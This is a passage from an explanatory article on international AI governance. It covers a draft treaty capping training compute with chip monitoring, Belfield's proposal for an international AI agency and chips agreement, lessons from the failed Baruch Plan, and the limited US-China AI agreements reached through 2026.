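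They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The table applies these limits to some familiar runs, as if a developer wanted to start each one today.

| Training run | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image-recognition program | 10^19 | Free |
| GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019 | 2 × 10^21 | Free |
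| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | Banned |
| GPT-4, released in 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Banned |
| A run at the US reporting threshold of 2023 | 10^26 | Banned |

The draft bans new training, so people could keep using most existing models. Guided missiles would also be unaffected. But a military program that needed a thousand times as much computing as ordinary image recognition would reach the lower threshold, and the armed forces would then need approval from a body that the rival country helps to run. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of computing produces more capable models.

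Inspectors would check compliance mainly by locating and monitoring AI chips. Coalition governments would trace sales, require owners to report their holdings, look for unusual power consumption, protect whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites at short notice. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Inside these facilities, inspectors would make sure the chips were running existing models, not training new ones. They would need physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways for the chips to report their own use.

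Enforcing these limits depends heavily on finding the chips, as a rough calculation shows. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, a legal, unmonitored group of 16 would need about two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach the lower threshold, so developers could evade the approval rule far more easily than the ban. Someone who hid 1,600 chips, which would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, could break the ban in about a week.

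Researchers can improve AI with better algorithms as well as more chips, so the draft also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would interview scientists to enforce this. Governments would probably find such a rule harder to accept than chip inspections. It is much harder to tell whether a mathematician is working on a forbidden idea than whether a building is full of chips, and an authoritarian government could misuse the power to question scientists.

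An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement. The coalition could pressure outsiders with sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and disrupt their projects if necessary. The treaty thus keeps something like MAIM as a last resort, but directs it at states that break a published rule.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, industry would lose money, and everyone would miss the benefits of more capable models. They also think the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They respond that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept in other fields, such as nuclear power. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

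### An agency and a chips agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggests a less drastic route, in which frontier training would continue under supervision. He bases it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and inspects nuclear energy, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have nuclear weapons.

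Each country would first regulate its own developers, for example by requiring a risk assessment before a large training run. An International AI Agency would align the national rules, check that countries enforced them and share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, moving from joint tests of models to trial inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to regulate, because those without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. Its members would begin with a registry of chips, then add random audits to catch smuggling, and later build controls into the chips.

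Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the supply of AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Auditors could also check a data centre without seeing anyone's work, for example by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips and noting which are too busy to respond in time.

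The incentive is weakest for China, the country that matters most. China makes its own AI chips, and Bessent said in November 2026 that it was ordering few H200s, the best American chip it could buy under licence. He also thought its chip industry was probably many years behind, so better chips might still appeal to it. But Belfield expects that the agency could take years or decades to create, and by then China may not need them.

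### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States proposed international control of the atomic bomb in June 1946, when it was the only country that had one. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it at the United Nations, wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Inspectors would be able to go anywhere they needed to. A state that broke the rules would be certain to be punished and could not use its Security Council veto to prevent it. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

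Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. All states would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss inspection. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

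The American and Soviet governments disagreed about who should take a risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have left the United States disarmed with no way to check on the Soviet Union. Stalin also had a bomb project well under way, so he was strongly opposed to a permanent American head start. Even a better-designed plan might have failed for that reason.

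An AI agreement would need to spread concessions over many small steps, so that neither side ever depended entirely on the other's good faith. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their treaty in stages. They would also have American and Chinese intelligence services help check compliance, which would make both states less dependent on an international body they may distrust. Checking would be easier than in 1946 in one respect, because large data centres use so much power that a rival can often find them from outside.

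No one has yet worked out how to enforce a treaty against a great power. If the council has two members and one cheats, the other can do little except resume its own training or attempt sabotage. The treaty would mainly help the other member detect the cheating early.

The two sides would also have to reach an agreement before either believed it was about to win. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to hold talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. But that confidence also gives Trump little reason to accept a limit, and the Soviet example suggests that China would not accept one that kept it permanently behind.

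### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments. Bessent said one aim was to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", an interest the two rivals share.

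China and the US held the first of the new talks in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

| Date | Step | What it commits the two states to | Stage of AI affected |
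|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Use |
| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing | Holding talks | None |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Another exchange by November; setting up the channel | None |
| November 2026 | Understanding reported by Bessent | Human involvement in major military operations | Use |

The United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, but they did not publicly define an incident or say what information they would share or when the channel would open, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). They also did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders would use "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according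 to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to the job. The United States has not taken the first step, since its task force is still considering whether to make reporting compulsory. A channel also helps only if both sides answer it, and after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

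The November understanding on military AI is even less definite. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, but no written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander's approval of the whole operation would be enough, or whether someone must confirm every strike. If approving the whole operation is enough, the agreement would change almost nothing for the United States, whose forces say that people already make the final decisions.

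It is uncertain whether the exchange due by November took place, as neither the US nor China appears to have confirmed it by early December. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was separate from the planned exchange.

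None of these agreements limits the training of models. The testing practices concern the release of models, and the two statements on human control concern their use. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to rule out an international agency. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but in its public accounts of the talks it has not offered to limit its own training.

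### Whether fear of accidents has been enough

So far, a shared fear of accidents has led to talks and a promised channel, but not to anything that anyone could inspect. Other motives may also have contributed to this progress. Both leaders wanted a calmer relationship and an extended trade truce, and a dialogue on AI was an easy way to show progress.

The Cold War offers some hope that talks between rivals can lead to further agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty that August against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect them, so their first limit covered tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. An AI training run is more like an underground test, because satellites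 can find the data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing.

The American and Chinese governments also have not had an AI scare comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. The break-ins of 2026 embarrassed American companies, but China had no obvious reason to see them as a threat to its survival. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, given their relationship. China is close enough to the leading American AI systems to believe it can catch up, so it has reason to keep trying.

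Relations between the American and Chinese militaries are at a similar stage. In November, their officers discussed crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea, but The Korea Times reported slow progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents, partly because officials in Washington disagreed about it. Ships and aircraft are far easier to observe than model training, and the two countries have negotiated about them since the 1990s.

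The AI talks also depend on the trade negotiations, where they began. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December. Neither government has committed to limit AI beyond the two statements on human control, so either could suspend the talks without breaking such a commitment if they let the truce lapse or if China retaliates over the chip rule.
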